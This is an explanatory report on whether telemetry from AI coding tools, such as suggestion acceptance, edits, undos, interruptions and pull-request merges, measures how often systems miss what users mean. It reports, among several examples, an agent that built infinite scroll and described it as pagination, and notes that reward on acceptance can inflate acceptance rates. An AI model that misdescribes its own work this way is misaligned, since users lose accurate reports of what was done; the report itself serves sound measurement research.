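# Acceptance, edit, undo and interruption rates as evidence that AI systems do what users mean

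## What it means to miss a user's intent, and what products record

Companies that sell AI assistants automatically record what people do with them, and engineers call these records telemetry. A code editor logs whether a programmer accepted a suggested line. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, logs that its user stopped it halfway through a job. Rejected suggestions, heavy rewrites, undos, interruptions and complaints in the next message are signals that the system may have done something other than what its user wanted. It is an open question how well counts of these signals measure how often a system misses its user's intent. Most of the published evidence comes from programming, because coding tools log such events in the most detail, and it may not apply to people who ask a chatbot for travel advice or a cover letter.

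### Instruction and intention

Intent fidelity is how closely what a system does matches what the user meant, including what the user left unsaid. A missed intent is a case where the two differ, whether or not the user notices.

A system can miss a user's intent by failing to do what the user explicitly asked, or by satisfying the wording of the request without doing what the user meant. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction between instructions and intentions to sort the breakdowns found in 20,574 coding sessions. In one case, the developer wanted a minimal database change so that a single column could hold empty values, and the agent broke this instruction by expanding the change into a full migration workflow. In another, the developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent built infinite scroll and described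 it as pagination, and the developer had to ask how to reach the next page. The request didn't rule out infinite scroll, so the agent missed the developer's intention without breaking an instruction.

The pair comes from a 2024 review of human-AI alignment by Hua Shen and colleagues, whose list of goals also includes preferences, desires, interests and values. Tang and colleagues leave those four out because chat logs do not offer reliable evidence about them. They also count a breakdown only if the developer visibly objected to it. This is a sensible rule for people reading logs, but it cannot serve as the definition of a missed intent, because objections are supposed to be evidence of misses, and under this rule every miss would include an objection by definition.

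Users can leave much of what they want unsaid. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a framework for testing agents on requirements that users expect but never state, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Silencing the phone completely would satisfy the literal request, but the user may well have wanted calls from emergency contacts to come through.

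Users also change their minds. If a user asks for a blue button, gets one and then decides she wants green, the system hasn't missed her intent, although her next message may look just like a correction. So the definition has to refer to what she meant when she made the request. This can be hard to apply, because many developers work out what they want by looking at what the agent has produced, and in those cases there may have been no settled intent to miss.

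### Why benchmarks leave a gap

An offline benchmark scores systems on a fixed set of tasks without live users. Such benchmarks are good at catching failures to follow instructions but much worse at catching missed intentions, because of how people build them. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes real problem reports from public software projects and runs tests on the agent's fix. In 2024 OpenAI released a cleaner subset, SWE-bench Verified. *UTBoost* (2025) recounts that 93 professional developers checked the tasks for fair tests and well-specified descriptions, and 500 tasks passed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) lists removing underspecified reports as one of the four steps in building the set.

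The filter makes sense because a test needs a right answer, but it also excludes tasks in which an agent could follow the wording and miss the meaning. A bare request to "add pagination" would probably not have passed. A benchmark version would ask for numbered pages of twenty items with a button for the next page, and the agent's score would depend on whether it could build them. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites experiments with underspecified variants of SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which agents' measured success depended on the information they received and on whether they could ask for more.

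Real users seldom write such requests. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern as progressive specification, in which developers start with a rough request and refine it as results come in. They add some requirements days later, in a new session. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) traced 34 tasks that ran over several sessions. Tasks with a larger share of requirements first raised after the main session also tended to have a larger share of their finished code first written after it (rank correlation 0.69), so the later sessions were changing the specification, not just carrying out an earlier plan.

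*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that testing before release cannot show how people and agents work together in actual use. This is the argument for measuring in real use, but the weakness of such measures is that nobody has written down the right answer to compare against.

### One session, from request to commit

Suppose a developer runs a website with 400 recipes on one long page. She asks a coding agent to "add pagination to the recipe list". She wants numbered pages, partly so that visitors can reach the contact details at the bottom of the page, but she does not say so. This invented session, modelled on the real pagination case above, ends with a commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history.

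| Step | What happens | What a product can log |
|---|---|---|
| Request | She types her one sentence | The text, the time, the session |
| Exploration | The agent finds and reads the files behind the list | Each search and each file read |
| Approval | The agent proposes changes to two files and she allows both | Two approvals, or a setting that approves everything |
| Work | The agent writes infinite scroll and runs the tests, which pass | The edits, the commands, their output |
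| End of turn | The agent reports that pagination is in place | The message and the length of the turn |
| Inspection | She opens the site and cannot reach the bottom of the page | Nothing |
| Pushback | She writes that she wanted numbered pages | Her message, as plain text |
| Interruption | The agent starts to install a new code library and she stops it | A marker that the user interrupted, and the last action before it |
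| Second attempt | She repeats the request and forbids new libraries; the agent builds page controls | Her message, and edits that overwrite the agent's earlier lines |
| Hand edit | She deletes a leftover piece of scrolling code in her editor | Nothing in the chat; a difference in the file at commit |
| Commit | She saves the change | The final code and, in some tools, who wrote each line |

The agent misses her intent while writing the scrolling code, but for some time afterwards every logged event looks like success. She approves the edits, the tests pass, and the agent reports that it is done. The first evidence of the miss is a sentence in ordinary English, which a person or a language model used as a judge has to read and classify.

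The signals also do not match misses one to one. Her pushback, the overwritten lines and the deleted scrolling code all came from the same misread word, so an analyst who added them up would count one missed intent three times. The interruption came from a different missed intent, her unstated wish to avoid new libraries.

### Who holds such logs

No public source covers every row of that table. Most of the evidence comes from four collections, which differ in what they contain and whose work they record.

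Anthropic has telemetry from its own coding agent, Claude Code. Some of its published measures cover all interactive use of the product. For questions that need interpretation, such as why people interrupt, it drew samples of 500,000 events from late 2025 and early 2026. Because it owns the product, Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. It has no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions on its public API, where customers build their own agents. Its researchers couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they had Claude assign the labels. The data covers users of a single product, nearly all of them doing software work.

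Among public datasets, SWE-chat comes closest to covering the whole table. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered it at Stanford from developers who had installed a tool by Entire.io and agreed to public logging. The tool saves the transcript of each agent session, links it to a commit and attributes every committed line to the human or the agent. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts, from 707 repositories (a repository is a project's store of code and history). About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

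SWE-chat keeps growing, and its results change as it does. In the first release, of April 2026, 44% of the code that agents produced reached a commit; in the September release, 59% did. The number of repositories more than tripled in between and the mix of agents changed, so agents may not have improved by that much. Any number from SWE-chat should be cited with its release date, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* still quotes the 44% figure.

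SpecStory is a tool that saves a developer's chats with a coding assistant as text files in the project folder. When the developer publishes the project, the chats are usually published with it. For *Programming by Chat*, Tang and colleagues searched the code-hosting site GitHub for these files and kept 11,579 sessions by 899 developers in 1,300 repositories, all from assistants built into code editors. The repositories are mostly small, young, personal projects: two-thirds have a single contributor, and the median one has 15 commits over four active days. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* repeated the search in April 2026 and included command-line agents, which brought the SpecStory part to 14,789 sessions in 1,441 repositories. Tang and colleagues then added 5,785 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat. They studied only what developers said in the conversation, so they did not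 count silent hand edits or clicks on "undo".

The fourth collection, WildChat, is the only one not specific to programming. Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for the public release of their de-identified conversations, and collected 1,039,785 of them between April 2023 and May 2024. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label failures in 100,000 of the English conversations. The answers come from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are now far behind the best models. The transcripts also provide less evidence than the coding logs, because they contain no commit to compare with the answer, and in 63% of the sampled conversations the user wrote only one message and so never responded to the answer.

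### Four links between a miss and a log entry

A signal from any collection is evidence of a missed intent only if the system missed the intent, the user noticed and then reacted, and the product logged the reaction.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent even when it hasn't misunderstood them. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, it attributed 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or excessive, and another 5% to users changing their requirements. The log entry is the same whether the user changed a requirement or the agent misunderstood it.

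Users may not notice that a system has missed their intent. If the recipe site had only fifteen recipes, the developer might never scroll far enough to see what the agent had built. Potts and Sudhof describe a more serious version, the confidence trap, in which the system gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it, so the transcript ends much as a successful one would.

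A user may notice the problem and say nothing. She may accept the result anyway, or close the window and look elsewhere. The most frequent pattern among the failures in WildChat is what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation. They suspect that failures often drive people to leave, but a user who got what she needed may leave in the same way, and the two look the same in the log.

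Entire.io's tool ties its records to commits. A developer who throws away everything the agent wrote has nothing to commit, so that session never enters the SWE-chat dataset, as Baumann and colleagues point out. The missing sessions are likely to include some of the worst. A language model rated the success of the captured sessions at an average of 73.2 out of 100. The share of sessions missing is unknown, but if they made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the true mean would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

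If a user doesn't notice a failure, or notices it but doesn't react, the result is a silent failure, meaning one with no overt user reaction. Potts and Sudhof classed 79% of the failures they found as silent. The difference between the two cases matters to a product team because asking users about problems can uncover only the ones they noticed.

The chain also complicates comparisons over time. If pushback per turn falls by a fifth after a new model goes live, the model may be missing fewer intents. Or users may have stopped checking its work, or found it quicker to fix small things by hand than to complain.

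## Acceptance rates: what a user agrees to when pressing Tab

Acceptance is the easiest signal to log, and most of the data on it comes from code completion. As a programmer types, the editor suggests a few words or lines in grey after her cursor, and pressing Tab adds them to her file.

She hasn't asked for anything at this point, so her intent is harder to pin down than it was in the recipe session. The output can only be compared with what she was about to write, which the tool has to guess from the surrounding code. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain acknowledge that this code sometimes contains too little information for Tab, the completion model in the code editor Cursor. Even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning couldn't always tell what the user will do next. A rejected completion may therefore be a bad guess about an intention the user hadn't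 expressed.

### How a suggestion reaches the screen

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes how GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, offers suggestions. While the developer types, the editor and its plug-in look for opportunities, meaning points where a completion might make sense, but not in the middle of a word. At an opportunity, the plug-in sends the nearby code to a language model on a remote server. If the developer has moved on before the answer arrives, the plug-in drops it. Otherwise it selects how much of the output to display in grey. The developer can then press Tab to accept the suggestion or carry on typing. If she types something else, the grey text disappears.

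Some tools add a filter that tries to predict whether the user will accept a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues recount that in 2022 Parth Thakkar found one inside Copilot, a small statistical model with eleven inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If its score fell below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor's model runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day, and it also shows a suggestion only when it has enough confidence in its prediction.

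Most opportunities therefore never produce a visible suggestion. Over four weeks, the average developer in GitHub's data had 13,085 opportunities. Copilot showed a suggestion at about one in seven of them (1,872), and the developer accepted 504 of those suggestions.

### What counts as shown

The usual formula is

acceptance rate = accepted suggestions ÷ suggestions shown

For the average developer above, this gives 504 ÷ 1,872, or 27%. The result depends on several choices about the denominator that are rarely stated alongside published rates.

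A suggestion may appear for a tenth of a second while the developer is typing quickly. If the product counts that suggestion as shown, it also counts it as rejected, although she may never have read it. GitHub's definition of a shown completion includes no minimum display time. The developer may also read a suggestion, agree with it and type the same characters herself. The suggestion matched her intent exactly, but a product that logs only the Tab key records a rejection.

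Suppose 100 suggestions appear in a morning, and 30 disappear within half a second. Of the other 70, the developer accepts 25 with Tab and types out 10 by hand.

| How the product counts | Calculation | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every suggestion that appeared | 25 ÷ 100 | 25% |
| Only those visible for at least half a second | 25 ÷ 70 | 36% |
| The same, with typed-out suggestions counted as accepted | 35 ÷ 70 | 50% |

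The rate doubles although the developer and the suggestions are the same in every row.

The acceptance rate also depends on whether it counts suggestions or lines. Hivel's *GitHub Copilot*, a guide from a company that sells software analytics, divides lines accepted by lines suggested. If a developer accepts three one-line suggestions, then rejects another one-line suggestion and one of sixteen lines, her rate is 60% by suggestions and 15% by lines. The method of averaging also changes the rate slightly. In GitHub's data, the pooled rate was 27%, while individual developers' rates had a mean of 26% and a median of 24%. The pooled rate is higher because heavy users count for more in it.

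An acceptance rate from one product tells us little about another. Ziegler and colleagues found a rate of 27% and mention a reported 10% for Microsoft's IntelliCode Compose. They attribute the difference to the kind of completion offered or perhaps the interface. Comparisons within one product are safer if its logging and display rules stay the same.

### GitHub's survey of Copilot users

In early 2022 Ziegler and colleagues surveyed Copilot users to find out whether acceptance rate was related to how productive they felt. They emailed the survey to 17,420 people in Copilot's free technical preview and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with twelve statements about productivity, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The researchers averaged each person's ratings into a score for perceived productivity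 and correlated it with dozens of usage measures.

Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the score, at 0.24. Ziegler and colleagues had also measured persistence, the share of accepted suggestions that stay in the code, reasoning that accepting a suggestion and then deleting it wastes a programmer's time twice. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of only 0.06 with the score, and the share unchanged after ten minutes didn't correlate at all. They wrote that this surprised them.

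The contrast owes a good deal to denominators, however. These persistence rates divide by accepted suggestions. When the researchers divided by suggestions shown instead, counting those that were mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, the correlation rose to 0.23, almost level with acceptance. This is because

kept ÷ shown = (accepted ÷ shown) × (kept ÷ accepted)

and the first factor on the right is the acceptance rate itself. The result therefore doesn't show that keeping code is irrelevant. It shows that once people have accepted a suggestion, whether it stays has little to do with how productive they feel.

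A correlation of 0.24 is also modest. It accounts for about 6% of the variation in the scores, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge how much remains unexplained. They reasonably suggest that persistence is a weak predictor because a useful template that the user edits can help more than a correct but obvious line.

That explanation also shows why perceived productivity isn't the same as intent fidelity. A developer may accept a loop that does the wrong thing because its structure is right and she can fix the body. Her survey answer may well go up even though the suggestion wasn't what she meant. She may also reject a line that matched her intent because typing it was quicker than reading it. None of the twelve survey statements is about whether Copilot wrote what the respondent had in mind. Each respondent also gave one set of answers about her general experience, whereas a suggestion misses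 her intent at a particular place in the code. People who like the tool may accept more of its output and also report that it helps them.

The usage data suggest that acceptance rates depend partly on who is coding. In the United States, the average rate was 21.2% during working hours on weekdays, about 23% outside them and 23.5% at weekends. When the researchers modelled individual users, the hour mattered very little. People who mostly worked in office hours accepted a smaller share of suggestions whenever they coded, and users accepted slightly more at their own usual times. A company's acceptance rate could therefore rise because more hobbyists had signed up.

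### Predicting the decision without reading the suggestion

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied how such circumstances relate to acceptance. They obtained six months of completion logs from a large technology company, covering 113 developers on 12 projects. The abstract reports 66,329 interactions, while the body reports 66,239. From these logs they built 54 candidate features describing the developer's recent habits, the project's history and the moment each suggestion appeared, and tested which ones differed between accepted and rejected suggestions.

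Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion when they or the project had a higher acceptance rate over the previous seven days. They were also more likely to accept when the tool triggered less often, when it had taken longer to produce suggestions, when the file had less code before the cursor, and when the editor was an older version. Jiang and colleagues removed redundant features and trained a small neural network on the remaining 12, using the first 80% of the logs for training and the last 20% for testing.

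The network predicted whether developers would accept a suggestion with an accuracy of 0.973. However, the reported precision and recall imply that developers accepted only about 9.5% of the suggestions in that test set, so a program that always predicted "reject" would score about 0.905. A second test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections is a fairer test. The network scored 0.922 on it, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

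Of the 12 predictors, seven describe the developer, four describe the project, and one is the editor version. None describes the current suggestion. Two of the developer features measure suggestion length, but only as an average over the developer's recent history. Jiang and colleagues tested three properties of the current suggestion (its length in lines, its length in characters and its similarity to the code before it), but none passed their tests for a meaningful difference. The editor version was the most important single feature. Removing it lowered accuracy on the balanced set by 0.096, while removing the developer's past acceptance rate lowered it by 0.039.

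The published results allow a rough calculation of how much of the decision this leaves for other factors, including whether the suggestion matched what the developer meant. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. With 9.5% of suggestions accepted, the uncertainty about each decision is about 0.45 bits. After the network's prediction, about 0.15 bits remain. Factors that the 12 predictors miss can therefore account for at most about a third of the original uncertainty, and they include misplaced keystrokes and ringing phones as well as the fit of the suggestion.

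The other two-thirds also involve intent. A developer's past acceptance rate partly reflects how well earlier suggestions suited her work, and someone who writes routine web forms will probably get better guesses than someone who writes device drivers. The editor version stands in for the version of the language model, which the company would not disclose. The company attributes the lower acceptance in newer versions to the model having fallen behind changes in the code libraries. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the similarity between a suggestion and the code the developer eventually wrote was one of the strongest predictors of acceptance. They describe the match with her ultimate intent as the most critical factor, but say nobody can observe it when the tool generates the text.

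How well suggestions fit probably affects acceptance, but the effect shows mainly in averages over a person, a project or a model. A single press of Tab is weak evidence of how well that suggestion fit, because the decision was mostly predictable before the text appeared. The overall rate may also change because the mix of users changes. Suppose enthusiasts accept 30% of suggestions and sceptics 5%. If enthusiasts go from receiving a fifth of all suggestions to two-fifths, the overall rate rises from 10% to 15%, even if the tool has not improved for anyone.

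These figures come from 113 developers at one company. That is a small sample for a feature such as editor version, because many of them may have changed versions at about the same time. I'd want the result repeated elsewhere before trusting the exact accuracy.

### How Cursor decides when to stay silent

Jiang and colleagues built their network to filter out suggestions that the developer would probably reject. This raises the acceptance rate without improving the suggestions. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor trained the completion model itself to withhold suggestions.

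They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises its reward will show a suggestion when its estimated chance of acceptance is above 25%. In general, if an acceptance adds a to the reward and a rejection subtracts b, the threshold is b ÷ (a + b). Choosing 0.75 and 0.25 treats one accepted suggestion as worth the annoyance of three rejected ones. A 15% threshold, like the one in Copilot's old filter, would make it worth almost six. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's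 length and for jumps to other places in the code.

This kind of training needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions many times a day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher.

If both figures are relative changes, as seems likely, the number of accepted suggestions barely moved, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The post gives no starting acceptance rate, but suppose it was 25%. Then for every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, users accepted 250 and rejected 750. The new model would make 790, of which users would accept about 253 and reject about 537. Seeing far fewer unwanted suggestions is a real improvement for users, but they would get almost no additional help. Someone who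 saw only the 28% rise in acceptance rate could easily think the model had become that much better at predicting what users want.

A stricter threshold for showing suggestions can raise the acceptance rate while reducing how much the model helps. Suppose the model has 1,000 suggestions ready. The user would accept 60% of 200 of them, 30% of another 300, and 20% of the remaining 500.

| Show a suggestion when | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Total reward |
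|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 310 | 31% | 60 |
| Chance of acceptance is at least 25% | 500 | 210 | 42% | 85 |
| Chance of acceptance is at least 50% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 70 |

The model and its suggestions are the same in every row. From the top row to the bottom, the acceptance rate nearly doubles, and the user gets 190 fewer suggestions that she would have wanted. Cursor's reward is highest in the middle row, so maximizing it doesn't simply maximize the acceptance rate. But the reward measures value by acceptance, so it doesn't distinguish a suggestion that matched what the user meant from one that she merely accepted.

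GitHub seems to have made a similar trade. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes a feature that predicts the developer's next change. GitHub compares each new model with the one in use through A/B tests, which assign users to versions at random. The November release showed suggestions 24.5% less often and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative, and if opportunities to suggest something were equally common in the two groups, users accepted about 4% fewer suggestions overall. They also hid suggestions 25.6% less often, so they may well have preferred the new version. The earlier April release increased both the shown rate, by 17.9%, and the acceptance rate, by 10%, which is much stronger evidence of better guesses than the November results.

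### Characters per opportunity

Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, an undated post for the completion tool Codeium, proposes a metric that a tool can't improve by staying silent. It multiplies five factors:

characters per opportunity = attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token

The attempt rate is the share of opportunities at which the tool tries to produce a suggestion, and the feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the screen. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The intermediate quantities cancel out, leaving the number of accepted characters divided by the number of opportunities.

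If each accepted suggestion in the last table were 40 characters long, the metric would fall from 12.4 in the top row to 8.4 and then 4.8, while the acceptance rate climbed. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool could raise its acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half and showing the parts one after the other, which would turn one acceptance into two with few extra rejections. This trick would not raise the metric, because the number of accepted characters would stay the same.

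Nick describes a case where measuring characters per opportunity changed a decision. Codeium trained a completion model with 60% more weights than its predecessor, and the acceptance rate rose by several percentage points in an A/B test. But the larger model was slower, so more developers had moved on before its suggestions appeared, and characters per opportunity fell. Codeium had to speed the model up before switching to it was worthwhile.

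His claim that nobody can game the metric, which he recommends for comparing products, is less convincing. Codeium counts every action in the editor as an opportunity and reports a value of 1.27. GitHub's 2022 data, where an opportunity is a point at which a completion might be appropriate, give an average of 2.14. The higher value doesn't make the 2022 Copilot the better product, because a company that counts fewer opportunities gets a higher score. The choice of denominator is therefore still a problem, but at an earlier step.

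The metric also rewards length. A developer who accepts a 400-character function and immediately deletes 350 characters of it adds 400 to the total. GitHub's *The road to better completions* partly addresses this by reporting 20% more "accepted and retained characters" alongside a 12% higher acceptance rate. Characters per opportunity measures help better than acceptance rate alone because it falls when the system suggests nothing, but it is no better as a measure of intent. It combined the effects of the larger model's better guesses and slower answers into one number, so a team that wanted to know how often the model had guessed wrong would need to separate them again. In the Copilot survey, its correlation with how productive people felt was 0.19, slightly lower than that of acceptance rate.

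### When the suggestion is a whole change

Agents ask users to accept much larger pieces of work. Inside an editor this is usually a diff, a list of lines to add and remove, often in several files. One decision covers many separate choices. Suppose each diff contains five edits, each with an independent 90% chance of matching what the user meant. A user who accepts a diff only when all five edits match will accept 59% of them, while a user who tolerates one bad edit and repairs it by hand will accept 92% from the same agent.

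On GitHub, the unit of acceptance is the pull request, a proposal to merge a set of commits into a project. Maintainers can discuss, change, merge or close it, and researchers generally treat a merge as acceptance. Most of the 2026 studies use AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that agents created in the first seven months of 2025. Today's agents are much stronger, so its merge rates are out of date, but the reasons for refusal still help show what a refusal can mean.

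Acceptance rates for agent pull requests also depend on the denominator. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) studied the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev from projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Maintainers had merged 71.5% of them, including 271 of Claude Code's 459 (59.0%). *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) excluded pull requests that were still open, which raised the rate for the same 271 merges to 71.3%. Excluding open pull requests also nearly removes the difference between GitHub's Copilot agent and Devin, Cognition's agent. With open pull requests included, maintainers had merged 43.0% of Copilot's and 53.8% of Devin's. Without them, the rates were 55.0% and 55.5%.

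*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers in its sample merged 475 of 567 Claude Code pull requests (84%), compared with 516 of 567 human ones (91%). The human figure shows that the refusal rate is well above zero even when no agent is involved.

### Why maintainers refuse agents' pull requests

In three studies, researchers read samples of refused pull requests and assigned each request a reason. Ehsani and colleagues classified 562 pull requests of all kinds. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers 306 bug fixes, and *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers 326. The studies' categories differ but fit roughly into the following groups.

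| Reason for refusal | Ehsani and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues | Alam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: the agent misunderstood the task or the reviewer's instructions | 16 (3%) | 2 (1%) | No such category |
| Possibly intent: unwanted feature, different approach preferred, or maintainers rejected the final solution | 24 (4%) | 8 (3%) | 16 (5%) |
| Quality: wrong or incomplete code, failed tests or builds | 133 (24%) | 41 (13%) | 126 (39%) |
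| Duplication or low priority: another change solved the problem, or it no longer mattered | 142 (25%) | 22 (7%) | 98 (30%) |
| Neglect or silence: no review, unfinished review, inactivity or no stated reason | 228 (41%) | 204 (67%) | 76 (23%) |
| Other, such as agent outages and licence problems | 19 (3%) | 29 (9%) | 10 (3%) |

Clear misunderstandings are rare in all three samples. The figure in the first row is probably too low, because Ehsani and colleagues' category for incorrect code includes code that solves the wrong problem. If all 19 incorrect-code cases and all 24 unwanted features were missed intents, the total would be 59, or about 10% of the refusals. Treating the share of unmerged pull requests as the rate of missed intent would still overstate the visible misses about tenfold.

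Two of the three studies cover only bug fixes, where misread intentions are less likely. Abujadallah and colleagues chose fixes partly for this reason. Repairing a bug means restoring correct behaviour, so they expected refusals to be due more to technical problems than to anyone's preferences. New features leave more room for an agent to build the wrong thing, as happened with the recipe site's infinite scroll.

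Unexplained refusals are a bigger gap in the evidence. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanatory feedback on 67.9% of the 654 refused pull requests they read. The figure for human authors was also high, at 62.4%, so the lack of feedback isn't much evidence about agents in particular. Some refusals don't involve any judgement of the work. Devin closes its own pull requests after a period of inactivity, which accounted for about a third of its refusals in their sample, and one person had opened a pull request just to see how Copilot would handle it.

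Studies also differ on how often fixes are refused without a clear reason. Alam and colleagues put only 4% of refused fixes under "no stated reason", while Abujadallah and colleagues could find no clear reason for 49%. Both took their fixes from AIDev, but only Alam and colleagues included OpenAI's Codex, whose refused fixes mostly involved failed tests. They also followed links to other pull requests to see whether someone else had fixed the bug. Labelling the reasons is also hard, since the first two labellers in Abujadallah and colleagues' study disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases.

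Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, used broader categories and came to a similar view. They attributed 35.7% of 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent and 31.2% to workflow causes such as duplicates, and found no visible reason for the other 33.1%. Even their "clear failure" mostly means failing checks or a reviewer's comment that the code doesn't work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work on agent pull requests for describing outcomes without measuring what reviewers point to.

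A merge also depends on what the project's maintainers want, and the person who prompted the agent may be from outside the project. If she asks for a dark mode and gets exactly the one she wanted, the maintainers may still refuse it because they don't want a dark mode. The log then shows a rejection even though the agent did what she meant. To tell this apart from a case where the agent misunderstood her, a researcher would need her original prompt, which a pull request often doesn't include.

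Merges are also ambiguous evidence of success. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests had needed feedback or commits from a reviewer first. This was true of 29 out of 49 for Copilot and 1 out of 167 for Codex, a difference that may reflect the projects' review habits as much as the agents. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 28.3% of agent pull requests almost immediately, and that many of these were small changes that needed little discussion. But *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review, and a maintainer who merges a change without reading it has not judged whether the agent understood the request.

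## Edits and undos: what happens to the output afterwards

Developers often accept code before running it, and may change their minds later. Companies therefore also record what happens to the output after acceptance. They can measure how much of the text users change, trace which of the agent's lines reach the next commit, and log whether users undo the work entirely.

### Snapshots and edit distance

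The simplest method checks accepted text at fixed delays. When the user accepts a suggestion, the editor stores the text and its position in the file. It then compares the stored text with what is in that place later, for example after 30 seconds and again after ten minutes. GitHub's persistence rates for Copilot came from checks like these.

The usual measure of change is edit distance, written d(a, b), which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn text a into text b. Long texts leave room for more edits, so analysts divide by the length of the longer text:

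normalised edit distance = d(a, b) ÷ max(|a|, |b|)

The result is 0 if the user left the text unchanged and 1 if none of it remains. Some products log similarity instead. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, a guide to the metrics in its VS Code editor, lists a score from 0 to 1 based on the 4-grams (overlapping runs of four symbols) that the old and new text share. It also lists a separate "no revert" survival score.

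None of these scores measures how much an edit matters. Suppose the owner of the recipe site asks for a list of recipes that nobody has updated for a year, because she wants to archive them. The agent writes this line of Python, in which `age_days` is the number of days since the last update:

`old = [r for r in recipes if r.age_days < 365]`

The comparison operator is reversed, so if 90 of her 400 recipes are out of date, the list contains the other 310 and none of the 90. She changes `<` to `>`, which is one edit in a line of 46 characters, so the normalised edit distance is 1 ÷ 46, or about 0.02.

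Now suppose the agent had got the comparison right and she simply preferred longer names:

`old_recipes = [recipe for recipe in recipes if recipe.age_days > 365]`

She has added 23 characters and the new line has 69, so the distance is 0.33, even though the program does exactly what it did before. This harmless edit scores fifteen times as high as the one that corrected a completely wrong result. A 4-gram score has the same weakness, since changing one symbol alters at most four of the 4-grams.

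A product could compare the structure of the two programs, ignoring variable names and layout. The renaming would then count as no change, and so would the changes that automatic formatters make when a user saves a file. But the reversed comparison would still count as one altered symbol. To see how much that symbol matters, someone would have to run both versions on the same recipes and compare the lists, which is seldom practical after every edit.

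The score also depends on how long after acceptance the snapshot is taken. Suppose she accepts the faulty line at 10:00, lengthens the names at 10:05, finds and fixes the wrong comparison at 10:40, and deletes the line the next day because she has given up on the archive. Snapshots after 30 seconds, ten minutes, an hour and two days would give 0, 0.33, 0.35 and 1. The fix at 10:40 is the only edit that the agent's mistake caused, and it changes the score by about 0.01. If she had moved the line to another file, a snapshot of its old position would have recorded a deletion.

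### Tracing lines into a commit

A commit is a more natural moment for the comparison because the developer chooses when to make it. According to Entire's *Core concepts* documentation, the tool behind SWE-chat records what the developer has changed before each agent run and adds up her edits again when she commits. It then attaches the agent's share to the commit as a note, such as "73% agent (146/200 lines)".

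We can learn little about the agent's success from this percentage, because it describes only the commit. The 146 lines might be nearly everything the agent wrote, or about a tenth of 1,500 lines that the developer mostly threw away.

To recover the discarded part, Baumann and colleagues replay the session. They take the file as it stood before the agent started and apply each of the agent's file edits in order. After every edit they compare the file line by line with its previous state and tag each line as original or agent-written. Then they check which of the agent's lines appear in the commit. The counts give two rates:

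coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent produced

survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines in place when the agent finished

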